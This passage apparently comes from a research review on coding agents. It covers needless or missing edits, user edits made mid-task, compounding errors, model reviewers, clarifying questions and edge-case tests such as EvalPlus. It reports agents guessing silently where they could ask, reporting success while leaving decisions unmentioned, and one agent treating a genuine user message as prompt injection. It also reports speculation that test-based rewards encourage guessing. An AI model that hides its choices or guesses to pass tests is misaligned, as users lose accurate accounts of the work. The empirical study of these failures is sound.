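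The fourth instruction made both models more likely to leave broken code unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks in which a weak model had already applied a fix that didn't work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet changed nothing in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Under the fourth instruction, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

Both models therefore left broken code alone more often than working code. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, since the 150 tasks were hard enough that the weak model failed them. Even so, an agent's decision to change nothing did not indicate that the code was correct.

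### Code that changes during the work

An agent's information about the code can also go out of date. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users had changed the repository themselves in 59.0% of the real coding sessions they analysed. To study the effect, they built SWE-Touch, in which a simulated user edits a file while the agent is working on it.

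The edits were small, averaging seven changed lines, and each one conflicted with the correct solution. When the agent opened the relevant code, the harness tried to insert the edit, up to three times in total, with a message from the user insisting that the edit was right. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, nine models lost an average of 7.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, but MiniMax M2.7 fell from 76.5% to 62.7%, dropping from third place to eighth. Qwen3-Coder lost the most, 16.5 points.

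Interruption alone does not explain the loss, because seven of the models lost an average of only 0.1 points when the user's edit was a step towards the solution, compared with 7.2 points after a conflicting edit. Tan and colleagues also tested the message and the edit separately on four models, with one run each, and the edit mattered more. The edit alone lowered every score, by 1.0 to 9.5 points. The message alone, which described an edit the user had not made, changed scores by between −2.0 and +3.0 points.

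In one failure, Claude Opus 4.8 overlooked an edit even after several messages about it. The task was to fix a crash in Django, a web framework, where one line compared a missing value with a number. The simulated user added a block of code further down that put a delete option on a form where it didn't belong. The agent dismissed the user's message as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack a model, and correctly noted that the faulty line was unchanged. It repaired that line correctly but never removed the user's block, which was in the file three times by the end. The agent saw the unwanted delete option in its own check but took it for the intended behaviour. The same model had solved the task when working alone.

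The agent had some reason to be suspicious. It described the message as text inside a command's output, where a user's words would not normally appear. An interface that clearly marked user messages might have prevented this failure.

Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In some of those runs, the agent may have noticed the conflict but deferred to a user who kept insisting, which could be the right decision with a real user. Edits made without a message are better evidence of misreading, because the user did not insist on them. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points from these silent edits and 12.0 when a message accompanied the edits, so most of its loss did not depend on the user's insistence.

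### Mistakes that become context for later requests

An agent may misread code it wrote itself. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents long series of requests on the same project. The "broken assumptions" are the agent's own unnoticed mistakes, not false statements by the user. The next request builds on these mistakes as if the code were correct.

Cuadron and Gupta made the tasks from the histories of 140 Python repositories. They looked for stretches in which developers had changed both the program and its tests, and kept those in which the new tests failed before the change and passed after it. Language models wrote a specification for each change from the developers' tests, and models from three families had to agree that it gave enough information. There are 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes. Each change is given to the agent as a request in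 a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests check every request, but the agent never sees the results.

Ten models completed 51% of the chains on average, from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests, even if the model broke something along the way. Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% with a success rate of about 95% on single requests, but most of that gap is expected because a chain has many chances to fail. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent requests would get through all of them without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The models completed 39% of chains without a mistake.

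Running the same request on different versions of the code gives better evidence. When an agent's earlier work had passed its tests, the next request succeeded almost as often as it did on the human developers' code, with differences between −3.6 and +0.8 points. When the earlier work contained an undetected mistake, the next request failed 9 to 19 points more often than on the developers' code. The extra failures therefore came from mistakes in the agent's code, not from the fact that an agent had written it.

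Agents could find some of these mistakes when they had a reason to look. Without any feedback, they fixed 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests during the next request. When they were told once, without details, that verification had failed and were given a chance to make repairs, they fixed 28% to 60%. They must have found those mistakes using the specification and the code they already had.

Asking another model to check the programs did not work well. Each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones for the same requests, without knowing who had written them. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. The table shows the results for five of the reviewers, in per cent.

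| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 |

GPT-6 Astra accepted far fewer wrong programs than Claude Opus 5.5, but it wasn't a better reviewer. It rejected about 60% of the wrong programs and 58% of the correct ones, so its verdict was almost useless for telling whether a program worked. Cuadron and Gupta measure how well a reviewer separates wrong programs from correct ones with Youden's J, the share of wrong programs rejected plus the share of correct programs accepted, minus 1. J is 0 for a reviewer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.15, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.01.

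These reviews were unusually difficult because an agent had already submitted each wrong program as finished, so most of the obvious mistakes were gone. Reviews of ordinary code would probably go better. Some of the programs may also have failed on a detail that the specification left out. No person has reviewed the specifications yet, and about a fifth of them were not solved by either of two models in trial runs.

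The three GPT reviewers each accepted far more of their own wrong programs (68% to 82%) than of other models' wrong programs (37% to 52%), although nothing identified the author. A model may misread the specification the same way when it writes a program and when it reviews it, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

### Proposed causes

There are two main explanations for why models guess silently instead of checking or stopping, and both involve training. The first is that models learn to guess from published code, which records what programmers decided and seldom mentions the alternatives they rejected. A model trained to continue such code learns to write programs whose purpose is already settled. This explanation is plausible but remains conjecture, since none of the experiments above varied the training text. One objection is that public text includes many bug trackers, where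 maintainers constantly ask for missing details, so the training text also contains plenty of examples of the opposite behaviour.

The second explanation is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For code, the reward often comes from passing tests. If passing gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a guess about an unclear request with a chance p of passing gets an average reward of p. Stopping without a solution gets 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Gloaguen and colleagues think that needless edits likely come from this kind of training, because nearly all the training tasks require a change, but they did not train a model to test this.

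If they are right, adding some bugs that have already been fixed to the training tasks would not be enough. The tests for those tasks pass from the start, so a needless but harmless edit would still earn the full reward. The reward would also have to penalise unnecessary changes.

In experiments, agents' behaviour depends heavily on which outcomes their instructions and tools allow for. Telling agents to change nothing if the bug was absent raised the rate at which they correctly made no changes by 15.5 points for Sonnet and 28.0 for GPT-5.4 mini. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased that rate by only about 4 points, within the margin of error. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found something similar when they gave agents repair tasks with an obstacle that only outside help could remove. In nearly every run, the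 agent collected enough evidence to see that it needed help, but 34.0% of runs continued until the budget ran out. Adding a tool for requesting help cut that to 6.7%.

A general reminder to think about the request seems to help much less. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), prompting models to check their interpretation of the request before editing changed Claude's success rate from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. That experiment measured repairs of real bugs, so it is not directly comparable with the tests on bugs that no longer existed.

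These results fit the reinforcement-learning explanation but don't confirm it. A model could have learned the same habits from public repositories, where a bug report is often followed by a fix. The agents also usually left badly fixed code alone even though it needed repair, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that training has taught them always to make a change. They may instead have relied on superficial signs that someone had dealt with the problem, such as a recent entry in the project's history. Consistent with this, when Gloaguen and colleagues removed the history and the ready-made setup for running the program, the share of cases in which Sonnet correctly left fixed code alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0%. They removed both at once, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

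A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one only on tasks that require a change and the other on a mixture that also rewards leaving the code alone when that is correct. It would then compare the two on bugs that no longer exist and bugs that someone has only partly fixed.

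## Asking the user instead of guessing

An agent that has searched the project and still cannot tell whether "average" means the mean or the median must guess or ask. In an example from *ClarEval*, a simulated user wanted to "organize" a list of records. A GPT-5 model asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in ascending or descending order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the sort order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the records by ID.

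*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the skill into three parts: noticing that information is missing, asking a question that obtains it, and using the answer. These need separate tests, because a model may ask good questions when told to and never ask one otherwise.

### When a question is worth asking

A question pays if the mistakes it prevents cost more, on average, than the interruption. Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L minutes, and answering a question costs c minutes. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

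(1 − p) · L > c.

Suppose a user asks for a function to "return the average of a list", and there is a 60% chance that they want the mean. If they don't, discovering the mistake and having the function rewritten takes 30 minutes, while answering a question takes 2. Guessing the mean therefore wastes 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. With these times, asking is faster on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 2/30, or about 7%.

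Asking about rounding, by contrast, can take more time than it saves. If 95% of users are happy with an unrounded result and the others need 10 minutes to get it changed, a question saves half a minute on average but takes two minutes. The agent should leave the result unrounded and mention this at the end.

The harm from a wrong guess and the delay from a question both vary a lot with the situation. If a wrong guess would delete a customer's data, L is very large and even a small doubt justifies a question. If the agent works overnight, a question at midnight can hold up the work until morning, unless the agent has something else to do in the meantime. If the user can answer only half the time, the expected saving is halved.

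Searching the code before asking often saves the user time. If a search keeps the user waiting for half a minute and has a 50% chance of making a two-minute question unnecessary, it saves one minute of answering on average, so the agent should search first. In general, searching first saves time when the search takes less time than its chance of success multiplied by c, the time a question takes.

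When a request leaves out several details, an agent that judges each question separately can underestimate the value of asking. Suppose a program needs two independent details, and the agent guesses each correctly 60% of the time. Guessing both succeeds 36% of the time. Asking about one raises this to 60%, a gain of 24 points, and asking about the other as well raises it to 100%, a further gain of 40. An agent that decides 24 points is too little to justify a question may miss the 64-point gain from asking both.

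The hard part in practice is estimating p. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Only the first kind belongs in this rule, because asking which average the user meant doesn't help an agent that doesn't know how to compute a median.

### Problems with details deleted

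ClarifyGPT, from 2023, used disagreement between programs to generate questions for the user. The later benchmark HumanEvalComm tested whether models asked about flawed descriptions, but it did not record which detail each description lacked. ClarifyCodeBench, from July 2026, records the missing detail, so it can check whether a model asked for it.

Its 419 tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each problem and wrote a key question and its answer for each deletion. One detail is missing from 199 tasks, two from 169 and three from 51, an average of 1.65 per task. In one task, the remaining text asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

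The students sorted the gaps into ten types: terminology, behaviour, edge cases, indices and ranges, ordering and atomicity (whether updates happen one by one or all at once), output format, comparison rules such as how to break ties, units, the contents of collections, and numerical precision. Terminology and output format were the most common.

In each of up to six rounds, the model must either ask one question or write the final program. GPT-4o compares each question with the key questions. If one matches, the model gets the recorded answer. Otherwise the model is told that there is no ambiguity on that point, even if the question was sensible and the students hadn't thought of it.

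The benchmark scores the questions with two metrics. One, the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), rewards asking key questions early. A key question asked at turn i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 point at turn 1, 0.63 at turn 2 and 0.5 at turn 3. Repeated questions and questions that aren't key earn nothing. The benchmark then divides the total by the best possible total for that number of turns.

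TKQR on its own rewards a model for stopping its questions too soon. Suppose a task has two key questions. A model that asks three questions, of which the first and third are key, scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. The best possible total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so its TKQR is 0.92. A model that asks one key question and then stops scores 1 point, which is also the best possible total for a single turn. Its TKQR is therefore 1.0, although it obtained only half of the missing information.

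Optimal round adherence, or ORA, is meant to correct for this by scoring the number of questions. If n is the number of rounds with questions and K the ideal number, the published formula simplifies to

ORA = 2^(−4(n − K)² / K²).

The score is 1 when n equals K and 0.5 when n is off by half of K. But the paper defines K as the number of key questions plus one, for the round in which the model writes the code, and n excludes that round. A model would therefore have to ask one unnecessary question to score 1. If it asked exactly the right questions, it would score only 0.50 on a task with one gap, 0.73 with two and 0.84 with three.

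The reported ORA scores probably don't come from the formula as printed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a reported ORA of 0.22 and asked an average of 0.29 questions per task. With so few questions, the printed formula can't give an average above about 0.20, however the questions are spread over the tasks. Without the extra round in K, 0.22 is possible and a perfect questioner scores 1.

The table's two pass@1 columns show percentages for programs written after the model had a chance to ask questions and for programs written from full requirements.

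| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | ORA | pass@1, after asking | pass@1, full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 29.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 41.1 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 34.3 | 50.0 |
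| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 27.7 | 47.5 |

Models that are better at coding are not necessarily more willing to ask questions. GPT-5 wrote the most correct programs but asked fewer than half the questions the tasks required. Reasoning did not make Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask more questions.

The last two columns are hard to compare directly because the full-requirement scores can't come from all 419 tasks. GPT-4o scored 35.0%, but 146 correct programs out of 419 would be 34.8% and 147 would be 35.1%. All seven scores are possible with a set of 80 tasks, and the benchmark includes 80 fully specified ones. The gap of 7.8 to 19.8 points between the columns may therefore partly reflect a difference in task difficulty.

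*ClarifyCodeBench* also reports that models do much worse when a request has several gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the key question in 27% of tasks with one gap and asked both key questions in 8% of tasks with two. But if it had an independent 27% chance of asking about each gap, it would ask about both 7% of the time, so the second gap seems to add no special difficulty. The results by type of gap are unreliable. Three models each found all the gaps in numerical precision and 66.7% of those in units, which suggests that there were very few of either.

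Some of the deletions may not have created an ambiguity. In one of the paper's three illustrated failures, a stack starts with 100 cards and the program must process at most 100 queries, each of which adds or removes a card. The students deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack never runs out, but this follows from the two numbers. The model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack, although the request still said there were 100 cards. In another, the students deleted an example, but the request still asked for a shortest palindrome, and the model's program produced a longer one. Both failures look like misreadings of the remaining text, which a question would not have fixed.

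### Newer models on the same tasks

Three months later, the same research group tested newer models in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which allowed up to five questions per task. It reported recall, the share of key questions that a model asked, and precision, the share of the model's questions that were key. With the benchmark's ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 had 15.1% recall and 59.3% precision, Grok 4.5 had 16.0% and 41.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 31.8% and 44.7%.

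Newer models therefore still miss most of the gaps on this benchmark. They all ran at low reasoning effort, but the earlier results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 give little reason to expect that they would have asked more questions with more reasoning.

Coding harnesses did no better with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, which asked 6.3% of the key questions in Claude Code and 8.4% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The model also asked at least one unnecessary question on 32.5% of the fully specified tasks in OpenHands, compared with 5.0% in Claude Code.

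### Questions during software repair

Contest problems have no project to search, so results on them are weak evidence about agents that could find the answer themselves. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested agents on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, in three settings. In the Full setting, the agent receives the complete issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the Hidden setting, it receives only a short summary written by GPT-4o and cannot ask questions. In the Interaction setting, it receives the summary and can question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, who has the full issue, the discussion and the names of the files to change.

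The prompt in the Interaction setting tells the agent that details are missing and requires it to ask for them, so this setting tests how well agents ask questions and use the answers. To test whether agents notice missing details, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them either the full issue or the summary and made questions optional. A neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, while a strong one told the agent that its success depended on having all the details.

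The table gives results for both tests. The resolve rates with interaction are calculated from the paper's breakdown of tasks by whether the agent learned which files to change. "Missed" is the share of summaries the agent asked nothing about, and "needless" is the share of full issues it asked about.

| Model | Resolved with interaction (%) | Questions per task | Missed, neutral prompt (%) | Missed, strong prompt (%) | Needless, strong prompt (%) |
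|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 4.0 | 44 | 18 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55 | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40 | 3.8 | 81 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28 | 3.5 | 97 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 | 4.6 | 31 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 2.6 | 57 | 6 | 93 |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question when asking was optional, but it resolved 55% of the issues when the prompt required it to ask. With the strong prompt, Llama 3.1 asked questions about nearly every issue, even when the issue was complete.

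The paper also gives resolve rates of 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen 3 Coder, which do not match its own breakdown. For Sonnet 4, the 62% calculated from that breakdown seems more likely. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that interaction recovered 89% of the model's score in the Full setting. If 62% is right, the Full score would be about 69%, in line with the 65% to 73% that other sources report for Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified.

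All six models did significantly better in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, by "up to 74%". This must be a relative gain, such as a rise from 23% to 40%, because no model resolved as many as 74% of the issues even with interaction.

Claude Sonnet 4 was 89% accurate at noticing gaps, averaging 82% on summaries and 97% on full issues. With the neutral prompt, its accuracy was 74%. Both figures come from an unusually easy test. GPT-4o was told to make each summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue from it, and the summaries contained less code and fewer error messages than naturally vague issues. An agent could do well just by asking whenever an issue was short and had no code.

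The experiment also counted only questions from the first three turns, although many gaps become apparent only after work begins. *HiL Bench* places its gaps where an agent will encounter them while exploring and running code. It scores the questions with the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an agent does poorly if it asks nothing or asks too many questions. If a task has four gaps, an agent that asks only about one of them scores 0.40, while an agent that asks fifty questions to cover all four scores 0.15.

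The simulated user is also more helpful than many real ones. It answers at once, shows no impatience and can identify which files need changing. When it lacks a detail, it says so, while a real user might guess. The same questions would probably produce smaller gains with busy people, though how much smaller is unknown.

### Prompts, scaffolds and training

A stronger prompt is the easiest remedy, but its effect is hard to predict. Switching from a neutral prompt to a strong one cut the share of gaps that Claude Sonnet 4 missed from 44% to 18%, but raised DeepSeek-V2's from 31% to 94%.

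*Ask or Assume?* (2026) adds a second agent that reviews what the coding agent is about to do, looks for gaps and requests clarification if needed. On an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands resolved 69.4% of the issues with the second agent and 61.2% without it. This gain of 8.2 points is somewhat larger than the 2.2 to 6.0 points by which an unchanged agent's score can vary between runs. The second agent reportedly asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones, but it requires extra model calls even when no question is needed.

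Fang and colleagues' own method, CONTRA, checks each question before asking it. It collects candidate questions with two plausible answers each, and discards any question that is irrelevant or that the request already answers. For every remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, at least two of the three programs for each answer agree on an output and those two outputs differ. This is close to a direct test of the definition of ambiguity that Yang and colleagues used for Orchid.

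Requiring agreement within each group filters out most of the isolated bugs that can mislead ClarifyGPT. The table compares the methods on the *ClarifyCodeBench* tasks, in per cent. Precision and recall are averaged over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Precision | Recall | pass@1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | pass@1, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.6 | 19.3 | 56.1 | 62.5 |
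| *Ask or Assume?* | 33.0 | 23.6 | 55.5 | 63.7 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6 | 28.3 | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| CONTRA | 45.4 | 38.0 | 57.3 | 64.6 |

CONTRA doubled the average recall without lowering precision, but it hardly improved the programs. The pass@1 figures are consistent with counts out of 328 tasks. If so, CONTRA solved four more tasks than the ordinary prompt with Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven more with GPT-5.5, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

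The models may have guessed many of the missing details correctly, in which case the answers added little. They may also have failed mainly on problems that were too hard for them even with complete information. Testing them on the same tasks with the full requirements would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, higher recall on this benchmark is poor evidence that users will get better programs.

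Writing six programs to check one question also takes a lot of computation. A lighter version, CONTRA-Flash, checks a question only when it is about to ask it, which cuts the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, changed by less than 2 points for three of the four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 50.5% to 35.7%, below its score with the ordinary prompt.

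Training could in principle avoid these extra steps. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) trains one model to classify whether a request is clear and another to write a question if it is not. *Asking What Matters* (2026) instead trains with rewards for questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. For agents that make bookings or change orders, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

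Training with a simulated user who answers questions can weaken the incentive to guess that comes from rewarding only passed tests, because asking can then help the model pass. But the model might learn to ask about everything. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each question discourages this, since asking then raises the expected reward only if the answer improves the chance of passing by more than the penalty. The penalty has to reflect how much an interruption bothers a real person, which developers can't learn from a simulated user.

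### How often agents ask in real work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Users interrupted the agents in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on their output in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Agents rarely asked for clarification. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites an earlier release of the data, in which agents asked in 1% to 2% of cases and users corrected or rejected their output in 44%.

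The data don't show that more questions would have prevented most of these corrections. When someone reports that a program crashes, the cause is a bug that no question about the requirements would have prevented. People also change their minds or discover what they want only after seeing a first version. Baumann and colleagues used language models to label the turns, and these labels do not distinguish a wrong guess about the request from faulty code.

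The developers in *SWE-chat* chose to publish their session logs, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so other users may behave differently. Most sessions went reasonably well, with 87.5% rated at least 50 out of 100 for success. Many corrections were probably part of a normal exchange and took the user little effort.

### Burdening the user and searching the code

Critics of asking for clarification argue that developers who have to answer many questions might as well write the program themselves, and that a capable agent can often find the missing detail in the project. There is evidence for both points, but searching the project has limits.

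For their benchmark, King and Flanigan rewrote the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified as short opening requests without the details needed for a solution. A simulated user, Llama 3.3 70B, was given the complete issue and answered questions in one of several personalities. Unlike Vijayvargiya and colleagues, King and Flanigan did not give the simulated user the developers' later comments, since these can contain the solution.

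The study compared three agents with the same tools. One was plain OpenHands, one had a prompt that encouraged it to resolve ambiguities with the user, and one kept a list of the details it needed and asked the user for them until it had enough.

| Agent | GPT-5-mini: resolved (%) | GPT-5-mini: turns | GPT-5: resolved (%) | GPT-5: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 34.3 | 2.1 | 47.5 | 12.2 |
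| With a prompt to interact | 54.2 | 4.5 | 54.6 | 17.1 |
| With a list of details | 58.8 | 8.4 | 58.0 | 11.9 |

For GPT-5-mini, the prompt added 2.4 turns of dialogue per task and 19.9 points, or about 12 extra turns for each additional issue resolved. Moving from the prompt to the list added another 3.9 turns but only 4.6 points, or about 85 extra turns per additional issue. If a turn takes the user half a minute, each additional success took 6 minutes of the user's time in the first step and over 40 in the second. If a failed task loses the user 30 minutes, as in the example of the average, only the first step would have saved time overall.

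This calculation is rough because not every turn is a question and the agents also planned their work differently. GPT-5 resolved more issues with the list than with the prompt, and needed five fewer turns, which shows that taking more turns doesn't by itself lead to more resolved issues.

GPT-5 asked too many questions in some of these conversations. In one task with a very simple fix, it sent the user a long list of questions, and the user answered only two. GPT-5 did not repeat an unanswered question about invalid program inputs, and it wrote code that ignored such inputs when the user wanted an error. GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions about the same issue, which took the user less time.

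There is good evidence that searching the code makes some questions unnecessary. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask only about what they couldn't find. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information with 4.0 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did with 6.0, measured by how far the answers shifted a numerical representation of the task. Stronger models also gained less from being told which files to change.

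Searching for missing information also costs money. When Claude Sonnet 4 had nobody to ask, it explored so much and attempted so many solutions to make up for the missing information that Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 issues to save money. In King and Flanigan's experiment, the list-keeping agent talked to the user more than plain OpenHands did but cost less on average, at $0.38 per task compared with $0.48. These figures leave out the user's time, which for a paid developer would quickly cost more than the $0.10 saved.

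King and Flanigan also ran the list-keeping agent on 50 tasks without any replies from the user. The agent could still search the whole project, but the share of issues it resolved fell from 68% to 40% with GPT-5-mini, from 58% to 44% with GPT-5, and by 10 and 12 percentage points with two smaller models. The drop would probably be smaller for ordinary requests, because the researchers had removed exactly the details an agent would need. Still, the result shows that an agent can't find some information by searching the project, because only the user has it.

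Besides asking or searching, a model can choose a reading, write the code and tell the user about the choice. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that does this. After the agent finishes, another model reviews the request and the changes, and lists the decisions the request left open. In a demonstration, a developer asks the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The agent reports success, but the plugin points out, among other things, that Brotli needs a newer version of another package than the library requires, so some users won't get Brotli support.

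In 40 small tasks from six Python projects, the review added 116 decisions that the agent's own report had left out, bringing the total listed to 262. The plugin also raised the share of reported decisions that explained what was unspecified, what the agent had done and what the alternative was, from 2.9% to 46.3%. Claude Opus 5 wrote the code, reviewed it and graded the reports, so an independent check would be useful. Fang and colleagues have not yet measured whether the reports save developers any effort.

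In the Brotli demonstration, coding took 40 seconds and cost $0.47, and the report added 90 seconds and $0.17. The user can ignore most of the list, so each item takes far less attention than a question that stops the work. But the user may overlook an item that records a wrong choice and continue. Later work would then build on the mistake, as in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, so a wrong choice is easiest to correct before the next request.

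## Edge cases that the generated program mishandles

Even when a request specifies every detail, the program can work in a demonstration and fail months later on a rare input. Tests often miss such a fault because few of them use the inputs that trigger it. If a fault affects a fraction f of all inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. HumanEval has about eight tests per problem. Eight random tests would miss a fault that affects 1% of inputs 92% of the time, while 764 would miss it 0.05% of the time. If the fault affects one input in a million, even 764 random tests would miss it 99.9% of the time, though a tester who deliberately tries zero or an empty list might find it at once.

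The table gives one example of each of five common kinds of edge case. Each request makes the right result clear, so each failure is an error in the program.

| Kind | Request | What the program does | Input that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Return the longest word, or an empty text if there is none | Takes the maximum of the list of words | An empty text: it crashes |
| Extreme | Return the largest number in a list | Starts with 0 as the largest so far | [-5, -3]: it returns 0 |
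| Duplicate | Label each number with its position | Searches the list for the number | [7, 7]: both get the first position |
| Malformed | Add up the amounts, skipping anything that isn't a number | Skips only blank entries | "n/a": it crashes |
| Very large | Return the nth Fibonacci number | Recomputes earlier numbers again and again | n = 100: it never finishes in practice |

The extreme and duplicate cases are the most treacherous, because the program returns a plausible wrong answer without any error message.

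### How EvalPlus builds extra tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus in 2023 to add tests to existing benchmarks. It first prompts ChatGPT with a problem's reference solution and some existing test inputs to generate about 30 new inputs aimed at difficult cases.

A conventional program then makes many more inputs by mutation, meaning small random changes that suit the type of data. It changes a whole number by 1, removes or repeats a list item, or deletes part of a string. It can mutate the results again, so [2, 3, 10] can become [2, 3], then [3], then an empty list. This takes much less computation than generating every input with a model. The target in EvalPlus is 1,000 inputs per problem.

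Some of these inputs make no sense for the problem, such as a negative length. The researchers therefore wrote contracts, which are checks such as `assert n > 0`, for 83 of HumanEval's 164 problems. EvalPlus discards any input that breaks a contract. A contract for the averaging function could rule out the empty list.

EvalPlus next runs the generated program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares the results, a method called differential testing. This works only if the reference is right, and 18 of HumanEval's were not. Besides the five that mishandled corner cases, ten had faulty logic and three were too slow. One of them checks whether a date is valid with this condition:

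```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true whenever the day is above 30, and the program rejects the 31st of every month. HumanEval's tests did not catch this error. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem. An optional last step cuts this to about 16 by looking for a small set of tests that still reaches the same branches of the reference program, catches the same artificial bugs, and exposes the same wrong programs by other models.

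Liu and colleagues also tried each criterion alone. The full set of tests lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 76.2%. Tests chosen only to reach the same branches lowered it to 86.0%, about a fifth of that drop. Tests chosen for artificial bugs lowered it to 82.9%, and tests chosen for other models' wrong programs to 78.7%. Passing tests that run every branch is therefore weak evidence that a program works. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found the same weakness with newer models. Test suites built to standard coverage criteria detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the researchers supplied inputs that trigger the faults and a specification of the right behaviour.

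One of the faulty programs came from ChatGPT. The task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. In short form, the program was:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The last line turns the sorted list back into a set, and sets do not preserve order. The program passed the original tests by luck. In a small set, Python's standard implementation places whole numbers by their remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first. When both input lists are [6, 8, 1], the program returns [8, 1, 6]. Someone who wrote tests from the request alone would have no reason to look for a boundary at 8, because it comes from the way Python stores sets.

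When Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on HumanEval+ in 2023, nearly every score fell and some rankings changed. Of the 120 ChatGPT programs that had passed the original tests, 16 failed the stronger ones. The open model Phind-CodeLlama lost only 7 of 117 and moved ahead of ChatGPT. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 81.2% on HumanEval+ in the Orchid experiment, and *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent systems score above 90% on established coding benchmarks. Even with stronger tests, short problems like these do little to distinguish the best current models. Adding tests in the same way also produced MBPP+, an extension of MBPP, whose problems originally had only three tests each.

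### Checking a rule on many inputs

An ordinary test is an example, such as "the average of [2, 3, 10] is 5". A property-based test instead gives a rule that every result must obey, and a library generates inputs to try to break it. For the average function, one such rule is that the result must lie between the smallest and largest numbers in the list. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this purpose, the test is:

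```python
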